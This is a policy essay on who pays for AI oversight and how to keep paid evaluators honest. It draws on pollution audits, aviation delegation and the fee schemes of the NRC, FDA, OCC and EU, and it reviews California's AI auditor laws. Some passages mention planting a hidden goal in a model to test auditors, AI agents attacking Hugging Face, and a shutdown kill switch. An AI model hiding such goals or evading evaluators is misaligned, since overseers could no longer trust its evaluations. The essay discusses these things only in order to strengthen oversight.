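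There is still a good case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders can, and much of the work is routine. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls the practice of giving company employees certification duties nearly universal in manufacturing. The FAA has also delegated some checks for decades, during which flying has become far safer. The system seems to work for settled designs and familiar standards, but it failed on a new feature, where the FAA most needed to hear doubts and the company was in the greatest hurry.

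### Can reputation, licensing or liability keep a paid reviewer honest?

Defenders of paid review say that a reviewer has more to lose from one scandal than it could gain from pleasing one client. Bonsall, a Penn State researcher, argues for example that rating agencies act responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain.

Gujarat offers a direct test because the engineers' rechecks showed which auditors were accurate. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants had hired themselves. Some were unbiased, while the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of auditor quality was associated with 12% higher pay per audit and 22% fewer costly penalties for the plant. With only 17 auditors, the difference in pay could easily be due to chance, but the difference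 in penalties was clearer.

Some plants paid more for an honest auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these were cleaner plants, which used good auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator said that it knew which auditors were good. Most dirty plants kept buying cheap, flattering reports. Reputation kept only a few auditors honest, because a reputation for leniency was also valuable.

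Reputation works best when the people who read the reports can tell good reviewers from bad ones and act on the difference. It also helps if no single client matters much. Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to certify electrical goods, can fail one company's toaster without losing much of its business. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can reward quality, since a large firm has more to protect and clients have fewer places to go, but they add that American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight. Three agencies do at least 95% of corporate bond ratings, according to Penn State, and they still gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron, but the fear of such a collapse hadn't kept its audits honest.

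Licensing depends even more on somebody checking the reviewers' work. Gujarat's regulator could already withdraw auditors' licences, but this made little difference until rechecks of their pollution readings made the threat believable. Similarly, a government that licenses independent verification organisations in AI needs a way to find out which of them are doing bad work, and it has to be willing to remove one even if that leaves a shortage.

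Liability gives a reviewer a reason to be careful when a victim can show that a bad review caused the harm and the reviewer has enough money to pay. Both conditions are hard to meet. Rating agencies have often argued in court that their ratings are opinions protected by American free-speech law. A small nonprofit evaluator couldn't pay for the damage from a major AI disaster, and the threat of a lawsuit might lead it to write vaguer reports or avoid the most dangerous systems. It makes more sense to hold the developer liable, as the law professor Gabriel Weil's insurance proposal would. The developer controls the system and can pay more.

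### What carries over to AI

Each signatory of the White House accord must have an internal team to check its monitoring, and this team is the closest match to Boeing's representatives. Its members will depend on the developer for pay and promotion, and will often know about problems before any outsider does. The aviation reforms suggest some cheap protections, such as a direct line to an outside body and penalties for managers who interfere. These would be useful no matter who paid the external evaluator.

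For the external evaluator, Gujarat's random assignment and repeat checks are the obvious remedies to copy. Both are harder to use in AI.

| | Gujarat trial | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations under review | 473 plants | Five model developers in the White House accord |
| Reviewers | 34 to 42 audit firms each year | A few hundred people, mostly at nonprofits and government institutes |
| What they measure | Listed pollutants, most with a fixed legal limit | Abilities, safeguards and company practices, with few agreed limits |
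| Time needed | About three days on site each year | Days to months for each review |

An evaluator with five possible clients risks losing a fifth of its market if it offends one of them. This makes it more important to take the choice of evaluator away from developers, but a random draw is also less practical in such a small market. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some would have to drop out of the draw for particular developers. Accenture, for example, would have to drop out for Anthropic because it sells Claude. A draw might also assign a biology specialist to study how a company monitors its agents.

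Evaluators don't have to be assigned at random. Random assignment worked in Gujarat and Italy largely because the company or mayor couldn't reward a friendly reviewer with another contract. A regulator or a pooled fund could get much of the same benefit by choosing a suitable evaluator for a fixed, nonrenewable term. The term should probably last several years, because an evaluator has to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that is expensive. The evaluator's staff might still hope for jobs at the developer, so the contract would need a waiting period before they could take one.

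A flat fee from the developer would help much less if the developer still chose the evaluator, because the evaluator's next contract could still depend on its findings. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee over a disappointing rating. But the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

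Repeat checks are the bigger problem. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same pipe ten days later and measure the same chemical. But an AI agent's results vary from run to run, and the developer may have updated the model or its safeguards in between, so two honest evaluators can get different results. There would also be few reviews to check. If five developers each had four reviews a year and a second team repeated 20% of them, it would repeat only four a year, so it could take years to tell whether an evaluator was biased or unlucky.

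Some parts of an evaluation are easier to check than others. A second evaluator can rerun a standard benchmark on a saved copy of the model, or read the logs of the original runs to see whether the first evaluator described them fairly. But there is no correct answer against which to check a judgement about a company's safety culture. The best available check is to let other experts see the evidence, so heavy redactions do more damage to this kind of judgement than to a pollution report.

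Planting a fault may be a better test of evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need to do this because pollution varied enough by itself. It looks feasible in AI, since researchers have already planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. A regulator could include models with a known fault among those an evaluator receives, without telling the evaluator which ones. The regulator would need the developer's help to make them and would have to ensure that the developer didn't tip off the evaluator. An evaluator that missed the fault might be incompetent rather than biased, but the regulator would want to know either way.

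More honest reports may change little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's moderately dirty plants had little reason to fear a penalty, so they barely cleaned up even though their auditors had become much more truthful. The White House accord relies on each company's own board to make sure the company fixes what an evaluator finds, and sets no penalty if the board decides to wait.

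## How do regulators charge companies for oversight?

Many regulators get their money from the companies they oversee. A company normally can't refuse to pay its regulator or hire a gentler one, so this arrangement avoids much of the problem in Gujarat, where honest auditors lost work. Regulators calculate their fees in very different ways. The method affects which companies pay most, how steady the regulator's income is, and whether a company that causes extra work pays for it.

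### Nuclear power: an hourly rate plus an annual fee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power stations. By law it must recover roughly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, except for some activities that Congress leaves to taxpayers. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts its budget at $971.5 million, of which taxpayers cover $152.6 million and fees have to raise nearly all the rest.

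The NRC first bills companies by the hour for work it does on their behalf, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. It calculates the rate like this:

Hourly rate = (pay of the staff who do the work + programme support + agency overheads) ÷ hours those staff spend on the work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) hourly rate for 2026 is $337, which is $788.9 million divided by 2,343,090 hours. Less than half of that pays the people who do the work. The rate rose from $318 the year before, even though the costs it covers fell by 3.3%. The NRC had lost about 121 of the staff whose hours it can bill, many through a resignation programme, while its overheads hardly changed, so each remaining hour had to cover more of them.

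Hourly bills raise only about 23% of the NRC's fee income. Annual fees raise the rest. To set the annual fee for a power reactor, the NRC takes what it spends on operating reactors, subtracts what it expects to bill by the hour, makes some small adjustments and divides the result equally:

Annual fee = $527.6 million ÷ 95 reactors = $5,554,000

Each reactor also pays $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and closed plants, for a total of $5,879,000.

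The NRC's resident inspectors are the closest nuclear equivalent to embedded evaluators. These NRC employees work full time at a power station, usually at least two to a site. The station pays an hourly rate, under the NRC's fee regulations, for all the time its resident inspectors are on duty. An inspector on duty for 1,800 hours a year would cost the station about $607,000. But the NRC hires and promotes the inspectors, and normally moves them to another site within seven years. The station can't send them away or cut their hours to save money. METR's position at Anthropic is almost the reverse, since the company doesn't pay METR's staff but does decide what they can see.

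Charging the NRC's hourly rate for six embedded evaluators, each working the 1,481 productive hours a year that the NRC estimates, would raise about $3.0 million a year. That would cover salaries, benefits and overheads in the low case of the budget given earlier ($2.55 million), but not in the high case ($5.4 million). The evaluators' computing would need a separate charge.

Under hourly billing, a plant that needs the NRC's approval to change its equipment pays for both the change and the hours the NRC spends reviewing it. A 1,000-hour review would add $337,000. This extra cost matters little when the NRC has ordered the change, but it could discourage a company from making a voluntary improvement.

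### Cheaper reviews for new reactor designs

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate for companies seeking approval for advanced reactors. Since October 2025, their rate has covered only the pay of the reactor safety staff who do the work, with no support costs or overheads. The 2026 rate is $154 an hour ($282.8 million ÷ 1,831,405 hours), so a review that takes 10,000 hours would cost $1.54 million instead of $3.37 million. Taxpayers are covering $19.4 million of the overheads in 2026.

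In August 2026 the NRC also began capping its fees for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* quotes the agency as saying that applicants will now know the maximum fee in advance. If a review runs past what the cap covers, the NRC still has to pay its staff. Annual fees cover whatever hourly bills don't, so the owners of existing reactors would probably pay the excess unless Congress shifted it to taxpayers.

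The caps are also meant to enforce deadlines. They come from a May 2025 executive order that directs the NRC to decide applications by fixed deadlines, which the agency plans to set in a later rule. Once it does, a slow review will cost the agency fee income, giving its managers a reason to finish on time even when the reviewers still have doubts.

### Medicines: a fee per application and per product

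The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies under a law that Congress first passed in 1992. A company pays once when it asks the FDA to approve a drug and then pays every year for each approved product. RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation, lists the fees for the year that began in October 2026:

| Fee | Amount | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,600,753 | −1.7% |
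| Application without clinical data | $2,300,376 | −1.7% |
| Yearly fee for each product | $416,857 | −5.7% |

Congress lets the FDA raise a set total, a fifth of it from applications and the rest from products. The calculation is therefore:

Application fee = 20% of target revenue ÷ expected number of paying applications

Product fee = 80% of target revenue ÷ expected number of paying products

The FDA bases the expected number of applications on a ten-year average (Lachman Consultants, 2026). Different strengths of one drug can count as separate products, each with its own fee, up to five fees per application. A company with five strengths of a drug would therefore pay about $2.1 million a year.

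Lachman Consultants suggest that the fees fell either because the FDA has lost many staff or because companies are submitting more applications that require a fee. The second explanation fits better, since the FDA's base revenue target rose by almost 6%, to $1.52 billion. Fees could fall despite that rise mainly because the total was spread over more applications and products.

A drug company knows the FDA's review fee before it applies, and pays the same whether the review is easy or hard. It owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the FDA gains nothing directly from approving it.

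### Banks: a fee that rises with size

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets no money from Congress, according to the US Treasury. About 94% of its funding comes from assessments, which are fees that banks pay twice a year, and the rest comes from investments and other income.

A bank's assessment depends mainly on its assets:

Half-yearly assessment = fixed amount for the bank's size band + rate × assets above the bottom of the band

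*Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) gives the OCC's 2026 assessment rates for banks. A bank with $100 billion in assets pays $1,208,933 plus 0.0027726% of its assets above $40 billion every six months, for a total of about $5.7 million a year. A bank with $1 billion pays $92,040 a year. The larger bank has 100 times the assets but pays only 62 times as much, because the rate falls as assets increase.

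Banks in poor condition pay more. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, and a rating of 3 adds 50% to the assessment, while a 4 or 5 doubles it. The $100 billion bank would pay $11.5 million with a rating of 4. The surcharge covers the extra supervision and gives the bank another reason to fix its problems. It also means that the OCC earns more from a bad rating than from a good one, whereas the usual worry is that reviewers will go easy on the companies that pay them.

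The OCC keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks and pays them out of the assessments rather than billing each bank for its own team. The hourly fee, which falls from $137 to $131 in January 2027, applies only to special examinations and investigations. A bank's ordinary bill therefore stays the same if the OCC sends two more examiners, whereas a nuclear station pays more when its inspectors work longer. This gives the bank less reason to complain about examiners' hours, but other banks help pay for the attention it needs, except where the surcharge applies.

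Fees set by size can raise more than a regulator needs. The OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* cuts assessment rates by 25%, partly because the agency's surplus had been growing faster than its budget required. In September 2025 the OCC (2025) had already cut the rates by 30% on assets below $40 billion and 22% on assets above that. Together the cuts leave these rates 42% to 48% lower than before September 2025. Banks had evidently been paying more than their supervision cost, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a cut this large returns spare money or reduces supervision, particularly when the OCC also wants to attract new banks.

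### EU platforms: a share of the costs, capped by profit

The European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, under a law called the Digital Services Act. The companies that run them pay for this supervision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the steps. The Commission estimates next year's costs, then divides them among the services according to their number of users and how much of the year they were under supervision. No company pays more than 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit for the previous year:

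Fee = the smaller of (the company's share of the costs) and (0.05% × the group's worldwide profit)

The Commission then divides the amount the cap removed among the companies still below their own caps. It repeats this until it has allocated all the costs.

The European Commission charged companies €54.8 million in 2025 to pay for its work in 2026, and every company paid on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Charging in advance gives the Commission the money before it hires anyone, but its forecasts can be badly wrong. It expected the work covered by fees to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, largely because it recruited staff later than planned and spent less on operations. It will subtract the €15.7 million surplus from its estimate for 2027, about two years after the companies paid it.

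The profit cap caused problems from the start. Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (October 2023) reported that Amazon and X would probably pay nothing towards the first bill of €45.2 million, because they had lost money in 2022 and so had no profit to charge, though Amazon's revenue that year was $514 billion. Snap confirmed that it would also pay nothing. Alphabet and Meta were to pay about €31 million between them, more than two-thirds of the total.

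Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* quotes Meta's complaint that loss-making companies pay nothing even if they have more users or create a lot of work for regulators. The Commission opened an investigation of X, for example, in 2023 and gave it the first fine under the act in December 2025. The Commission defends the cap as a measure of ability to pay. That is a reasonable aim for a small company in difficulty, but one year's profit is a poor measure of whether a company of Amazon's size can afford a few million euros.

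### The 2025 court rulings

On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting the 2023 supervisory fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong type of legal act.

Platforms counted their users in different ways, and some kept their methods confidential. The European Commission therefore used figures from two outside data companies and described its method in an annex to each fee decision. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that the Commission could use one common method rather than rely on the platforms' own numbers. But it held that the method belonged in a delegated act, because the number of users largely determines the fee. The Commission must consult national experts on this kind of regulation, and the European Parliament or the member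 states' governments can block it.

The companies didn't get their money back. The court kept the fees in force until the Commission corrects the mistake, but for no more than 12 months after the judgment becomes final. It reasoned that the companies still owed a fee in principle, and that refunds could leave the Commission without the money to supervise them.

The court approved the use of a common method but didn't rule on TikTok's other objections, including one to how the Commission applied the profit cap. The Commission's response, reported by TechCentral.ie, that the court had confirmed its method is therefore only partly right. In newer cases that raise some of the same issues, Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat are challenging the use of group-wide profit and the user figures, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). At the end of March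 2026, the Commission counted eleven pending cases, including appeals over both of the 2025 judgments.

A legislature that wants to charge AI developers by size could avoid this dispute by defining size in the law itself. That would be harder than it was for platforms because many people use a developer's models through another company's product, so a user count could miss them or count them twice. Revenue is easier to audit, but a company such as Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its advertising revenue. Spending on computing may track the risk better, though companies use the same computers for AI and other work.

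### The same developer under four fees

Suppose a regulator spends $50 million a year overseeing five frontier developers. Its staff work 125,000 billable hours, which cost $400 each. One developer takes up 30,000 of those hours because its agents have caused several incidents. That developer earns $10 billion of the five companies' combined $100 billion in AI revenue, and it lost $2 billion last year. These figures are invented.

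The last column of the table shows a worse year, in which an investigation of this developer takes another 30,000 hours and raises the regulator's costs to $62 million.

| Fee | Calculation for the first year | First year | Year with the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 30,000 hours × $400 | $12.0 million | $24.0 million |
| Flat | $50 million ÷ 5 developers | $10.0 million | $12.4 million |
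| By size | 10% of $50 million | $5.0 million | $6.2 million |
| By size, capped at 0.05% of profit | No profit, so the cap is zero | $0 | $0 |

Under the hourly fee, the developer pays for all the work it causes. Under the flat and size-based fees, the other four developers pay for most of the investigation. Under the profit-capped fee, they pay for all of it, and their combined bill rises from $45 million to $50 million in the first year because this developer pays nothing.

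If the developer made a $2 billion profit instead of a $2 billion loss, the cap would be $1 million, only a fifth of its $5 million share of the costs. It would have to make a $10 billion profit, equal to its entire revenue, to pay the full share.

Under the cap, the five companies would also need at least $100 billion in combined profit before the regulator could collect its $50 million. Alphabet and Meta earn large profits from advertising, so a group-wide cap might still work while they are among the payers. If all five were standalone companies running at a loss, the regulator would collect nothing.

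Another flaw of a profit cap is that an AI developer that doubles its spending on training may report a loss for that reason alone. Its fee could then fall just as its models become more capable and need more scrutiny. A cap based on revenue would avoid this. At 0.05%, the developer in the example would pay its full $5 million, and a start-up with almost no sales would still pay very little.

Of the four, a size-based fee combined with hourly charges for investigations seems the best fit for AI. The size-based fee gives the regulator a steady income, and the hourly charges bill a company for the investigations it makes necessary. The NRC already combines a general fee with hourly bills, and the OCC's surcharge for poorly rated banks does something similar. But a developer might report fewer problems if each report could lead to an hourly bill. The regulator could reduce this risk by not charging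 for work that starts when a developer reports a problem promptly and honestly.

### What fees did to drug reviews

The longest-running public debate about how fees affect a regulator is about the FDA. In recent years, fees have provided nearly half of its budget and about two-thirds of the funding for its work on human drugs.

Drug companies agreed in 1992 to pay fees to the FDA because they wanted faster decisions. The FDA promised to meet review deadlines and used the money to hire more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The extra staff probably explain much of the drop. A 2003 study by Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and colleagues found that more staff shortened reviews whether fees or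 taxes funded the staff, so Congress could have achieved much of the speedup with tax money.

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported a possible harm from the deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks just before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

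FDA staff replied in the same journal a few months later. They said that some of the study's data was wrong, and that the differences were no longer statistically significant after they corrected it. Carpenter's team revised its data but said the pattern remained. In 2012 a larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

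The pattern is probably real, but its cause is less certain. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, or they may have spent longest on drugs whose safety was already in doubt, so that the riskiest drugs reached the deadline more often. The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, but a reviewer who is running out of time may find approval easier, because a rejection means more work and an angry applicant.

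If rushing caused the harm, the problem was the deadlines companies got in return for their fees, not the fees themselves. A tax-funded regulator with the same deadlines could have the same problem. The NRC's new caps are worth watching because they tie fees to deadlines more directly than the FDA's system does. An AI law that promised developers a decision within 90 days could limit the danger by letting the regulator pause the countdown when it finds something serious or when the developer is slow to provide access.

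### Does the regulator come to depend on the industry?

The FDA's fees make it dependent on the drug industry as a whole. No single company can withhold its fee over a disappointing decision, but Congress has to renew the fee system every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its terms with the industry. The current version expires in September 2027. If the talks failed, the FDA could lose much of the money that pays its drug reviewers. This gives the companies some influence over what the FDA promises to do, which they have used mainly to ask for faster reviews.

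A regulator's dependence on fees is more dangerous when one company pays a large share of them and can leave. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by assessments, as the OCC is. Its largest payer, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of its revenue, according to a Senate investigation. The office's examiners found serious problems at Washington Mutual for years, but their managers didn't force the bank to fix them. Its collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office. Banks could also choose their regulator by changing their type of licence, as Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, did when it left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007.

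With only five frontier developers, the average payer would provide 20% of an AI regulator's fee income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to its regulator. The AI regulator could protect itself by having the legislature set its budget and calculating fees from that budget, as the NRC does. When a reactor closes, the NRC keeps its budget and divides the cost among the remaining reactors. Losing one of 95 reactors raises the annual fee for each of the others by about 1%, while losing one of five developers would raise a flat fee by 25%. That increase would be hard on the remaining developers, but the regulator would not have to cut staff.

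Congress sets the NRC's budget, so political fights can still affect the agency. The NRC expected to bill for less work in 2026, partly because of a government shutdown. The OCC needs no appropriation, so it avoids this problem, but Congress has less control over what it spends and charges.

Funding oversight through taxes instead of fees doesn't guarantee independence, as CAISI's unpublished reports and the FAA's deference to Boeing show. A compulsory fee that the company can't negotiate seems safer than a contract it can cancel. The fee still needs protection from legislators and from the regulator's wish to please its largest payers.

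### Do fees keep small companies out?

Flat fees can be a serious barrier for small companies. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of it on the $10 million flat fee in the example. A $4.6 million application fee is trivial for a large drug company but could be a large part of a small one's cash.

Regulators reduce or waive fees for some of the organizations they oversee, and somebody else covers the difference. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application. In 2026 taxpayers are covering $10.4 million that the NRC doesn't collect from small businesses and $13.7 million for nonprofit educational institutions, as well as the overheads of advanced reactor reviews. The OCC charges its smallest banks only about $4,200 a year. The EU exempts platforms with fewer than 45 million users from its fee.

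Exempting small developers from fees would cost an AI regulator little, because most of its work would concern a few very large companies. But the exemption might have to depend on a model's abilities as well as on the developer's revenue, because a small company could release a dangerous model before it had any sales. Such a company might reasonably pay no fee, but it would still need oversight, which taxpayers or the larger developers would have to fund.

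A small company may spend more on staff time to comply with oversight than on the regulator's fees. Cutting fees, as the ADVANCE Act did, doesn't reduce that expense. A simpler process for low-risk models would probably help a start-up more than a discount would.

### Do customers end up paying?

Companies probably pass some of the cost on to customers, but the amounts are small. For a typical large reactor, annual fees of $5.9 million come to less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. In the AI example, the size-based fee is 0.05% of the developer's revenue and the hourly fee is 0.12%. Even if the developer passed on all of the hourly fee, a customer with a $20-a-month chatbot subscription would pay only about two cents more a month.

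How much of a fee a company passes on to customers depends partly on the type of fee. A flat annual fee stays the same however much the company sells, so it gives the company little reason to raise prices in the short run. A fee that grows with revenue or users adds slightly to the cost of each sale, so the company is more likely to pass some of it on.

Regulators sometimes make the same argument in reverse. Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that lower assessments will let banks "continue to reinvest in serving their customers", but the banks are free to pay the savings to shareholders instead.

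## What do new AI laws say about who pays?

Most new AI laws contain very little about who pays. From 2028 Illinois will make large developers hire an outside auditor every year, and a bill in Congress would make the very largest hire one too. Both let the developer choose its auditor, and both seem to be based on the assumption that the developer pays. California has more detailed rules on auditors' pay, but it doesn't require any developer to get an audit. Legislators have given the least attention to the cost of supervising the auditors.

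### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary rank, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal publisher, California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

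Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to get an independent evaluation, so a developer that never orders one has nothing to pay. The final text of SB 813, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO as a condition of developing or running AI in California. AB 1405 applies only to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

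A developer that orders an audit chooses the auditor and will normally pay. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Under AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), reasonable pay for an audit isn't by itself a conflict of interest. California has therefore approved developer-funded audits, although a donor or a public body could still pay instead.

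AB 1405 is stricter about other ties. Auditors may not review their own work, and they may not audit a company if a business relationship with it would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture might fail this test if it audited Anthropic, because Accenture sells Claude. In 2025 the bill would have stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of finishing its audit, but the final law only forbids them from looking for a job there during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

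SB 813 also requires an IVO to have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, which could be harder to satisfy than the rule on fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family that took part in the attack. An evaluator that can't afford to do its work without the developer's free computing depends on the developer in practice. California will have to decide whether this dependence disqualifies an evaluator, and whether free credits count as payment.

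Developers have one financial reason to buy an audit they aren't required to have. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can consider the fact that it was audited, though that doesn't decide the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. This would appeal most to developers that expect to pass, much as some of the cleaner plants in Gujarat paid extra for honest auditors. A developer with something to hide might prefer not to be audited, because the other side's lawyers could obtain the report.

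### The cost of supervising the auditors

California's Government Operations Agency has to run both schemes, but only AB 1405 lets it charge for the work. The agency will set a yearly registration fee for auditors, no higher than the reasonable cost of running the registry. The fees go into a special fund, which the agency can spend only when the Legislature appropriates it.

SB 813 appropriates no money and authorizes no fees, yet the agency must write the criteria for IVOs, process their applications, convene working groups and decide when to suspend an IVO. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in July 2026, when it would have given much of this work to a new state commission. GovBuddy's summary of an earlier version includes fees to offset the commission's costs. The final text has neither the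 commission nor the fees. Unless the Legislature funds the work in the state budget, SB 813 is an unfunded mandate on the agency.

The only published estimate is for AB 1405. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected the registry to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. That would cover building a public website for registration and complaints, staff to run the scheme, and help with enforcement. This is a lot for what is mainly a list of auditors. By comparison, CAISI, the federal government's testing centre, received an appropriation of $10 million in 2026 to test frontier models.

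If auditors had to cover the whole cost, the fee would depend on how many of them registered:

| Registered auditors | Yearly fee if the registry costs $5 million | Yearly fee if it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 250 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

A fee of $200,000 would be about 70% of the lowest salary that METR advertises for an evaluator. A commercial auditor could pass the fee on to its clients. METR doesn't charge developers, so if it registered, its donors would pay for California to supervise it. The number of auditors may be large, because the law also covers audits of ordinary business software that uses AI. But few firms will have much reason to register until more state laws require audits. The agency can charge less than its full costs, in which case taxpayers would make up the difference.

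Taxpayers will probably pay for the start-up work, because the agency has to build the registry before it can collect fees.

AB 1405 came before the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2025 and took another year to become law. Cost is a plausible reason for the delay, because the committee normally sets aside any bill that would cost a single state fund more than $150,000 a year so that it can weigh the expensive ones together. But powerful business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed the bill. They called it premature because there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, and said audits would be costly and could stifle innovation. The final law still needs a website, staff and a complaints system, so legislators probably didn't pass it because it had become cheap. They did make it easier to pay for by pushing the start date back from 2027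 to 2029 and replacing an enrolment fee with a yearly one, but the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 probably did more to get it passed.

The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants, warned in 2025 that two regulators might end up overseeing the same people at extra cost. The final law deals with this by letting licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law on AI audits, the board must investigate and report back. The board gets most of its money from accountants' licence fees, so accountants who never audit an AI system may help pay for investigating those who do.

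### Where the IVO idea comes from

The IVO model grew out of what Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, calls regulatory markets. Hadfield applied the idea to AI in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the expertise to keep up with AI and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

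Under their proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses several private regulators to develop their own ways of achieving it. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcome.

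This suits a government that is short of money, because developers pay for the evaluations and the public pays only to supervise the evaluators. It also helps the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". A legal duty to hire a licensed evaluator would provide one by giving evaluators a steady income.

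Private regulators might also compete by being lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark argue that the government would catch them by checking outcomes. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, makes a similar argument when it praises the government's power to revoke a licence if a verifier's work fails "in the field". This could work well for common harms. If one private regulator's clients had twice as many accidents with driverless cars as another's, the government would soon notice. But a lax IVO could approve unsafe frontier models for years before one of them caused a catastrophe, and revoking its licence then would be too late to prevent the harm. The government would have to inspect the IVOs' work directly, which requires the expert staff that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

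Under SB 813, California will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) and can remove the designation, but developers don't have to buy anything from them. A designated IVO may therefore have few clients.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought their deadlines forward. The Government Operations Agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than the law required. The date for the auditor registry is almost certainly 1 December 2027. Mondaq's summary gives both that date and 1 May, but 1 May is the deadline for the IVO criteria, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also gives the December date for the registry.

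Auditors still don't have to register until January 2029, so the agency may spend more than a year running a registry that many auditors don't need to join, with little fee income to pay for it. A governor can order an agency to work faster, but only the Legislature can give it more money.

The order also gave the agency and the state's emergency services office until 16 November to recommend whether developers should have IVOs on site, and whether IVOs should check the safety documents that developers already file. They also had to consider a "kill switch", a way to shut down a model in an emergency. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill switch two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

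The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends making the IVO system compulsory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on it. The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

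The report addresses two parts of the payment question that SB 813 did not. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers, so that developers no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they can keep working with them. METR takes no fees, so the pressure Saurous described comes only from needing access. State assignment would relieve much of that pressure if developers also had to give the assigned evaluators access.

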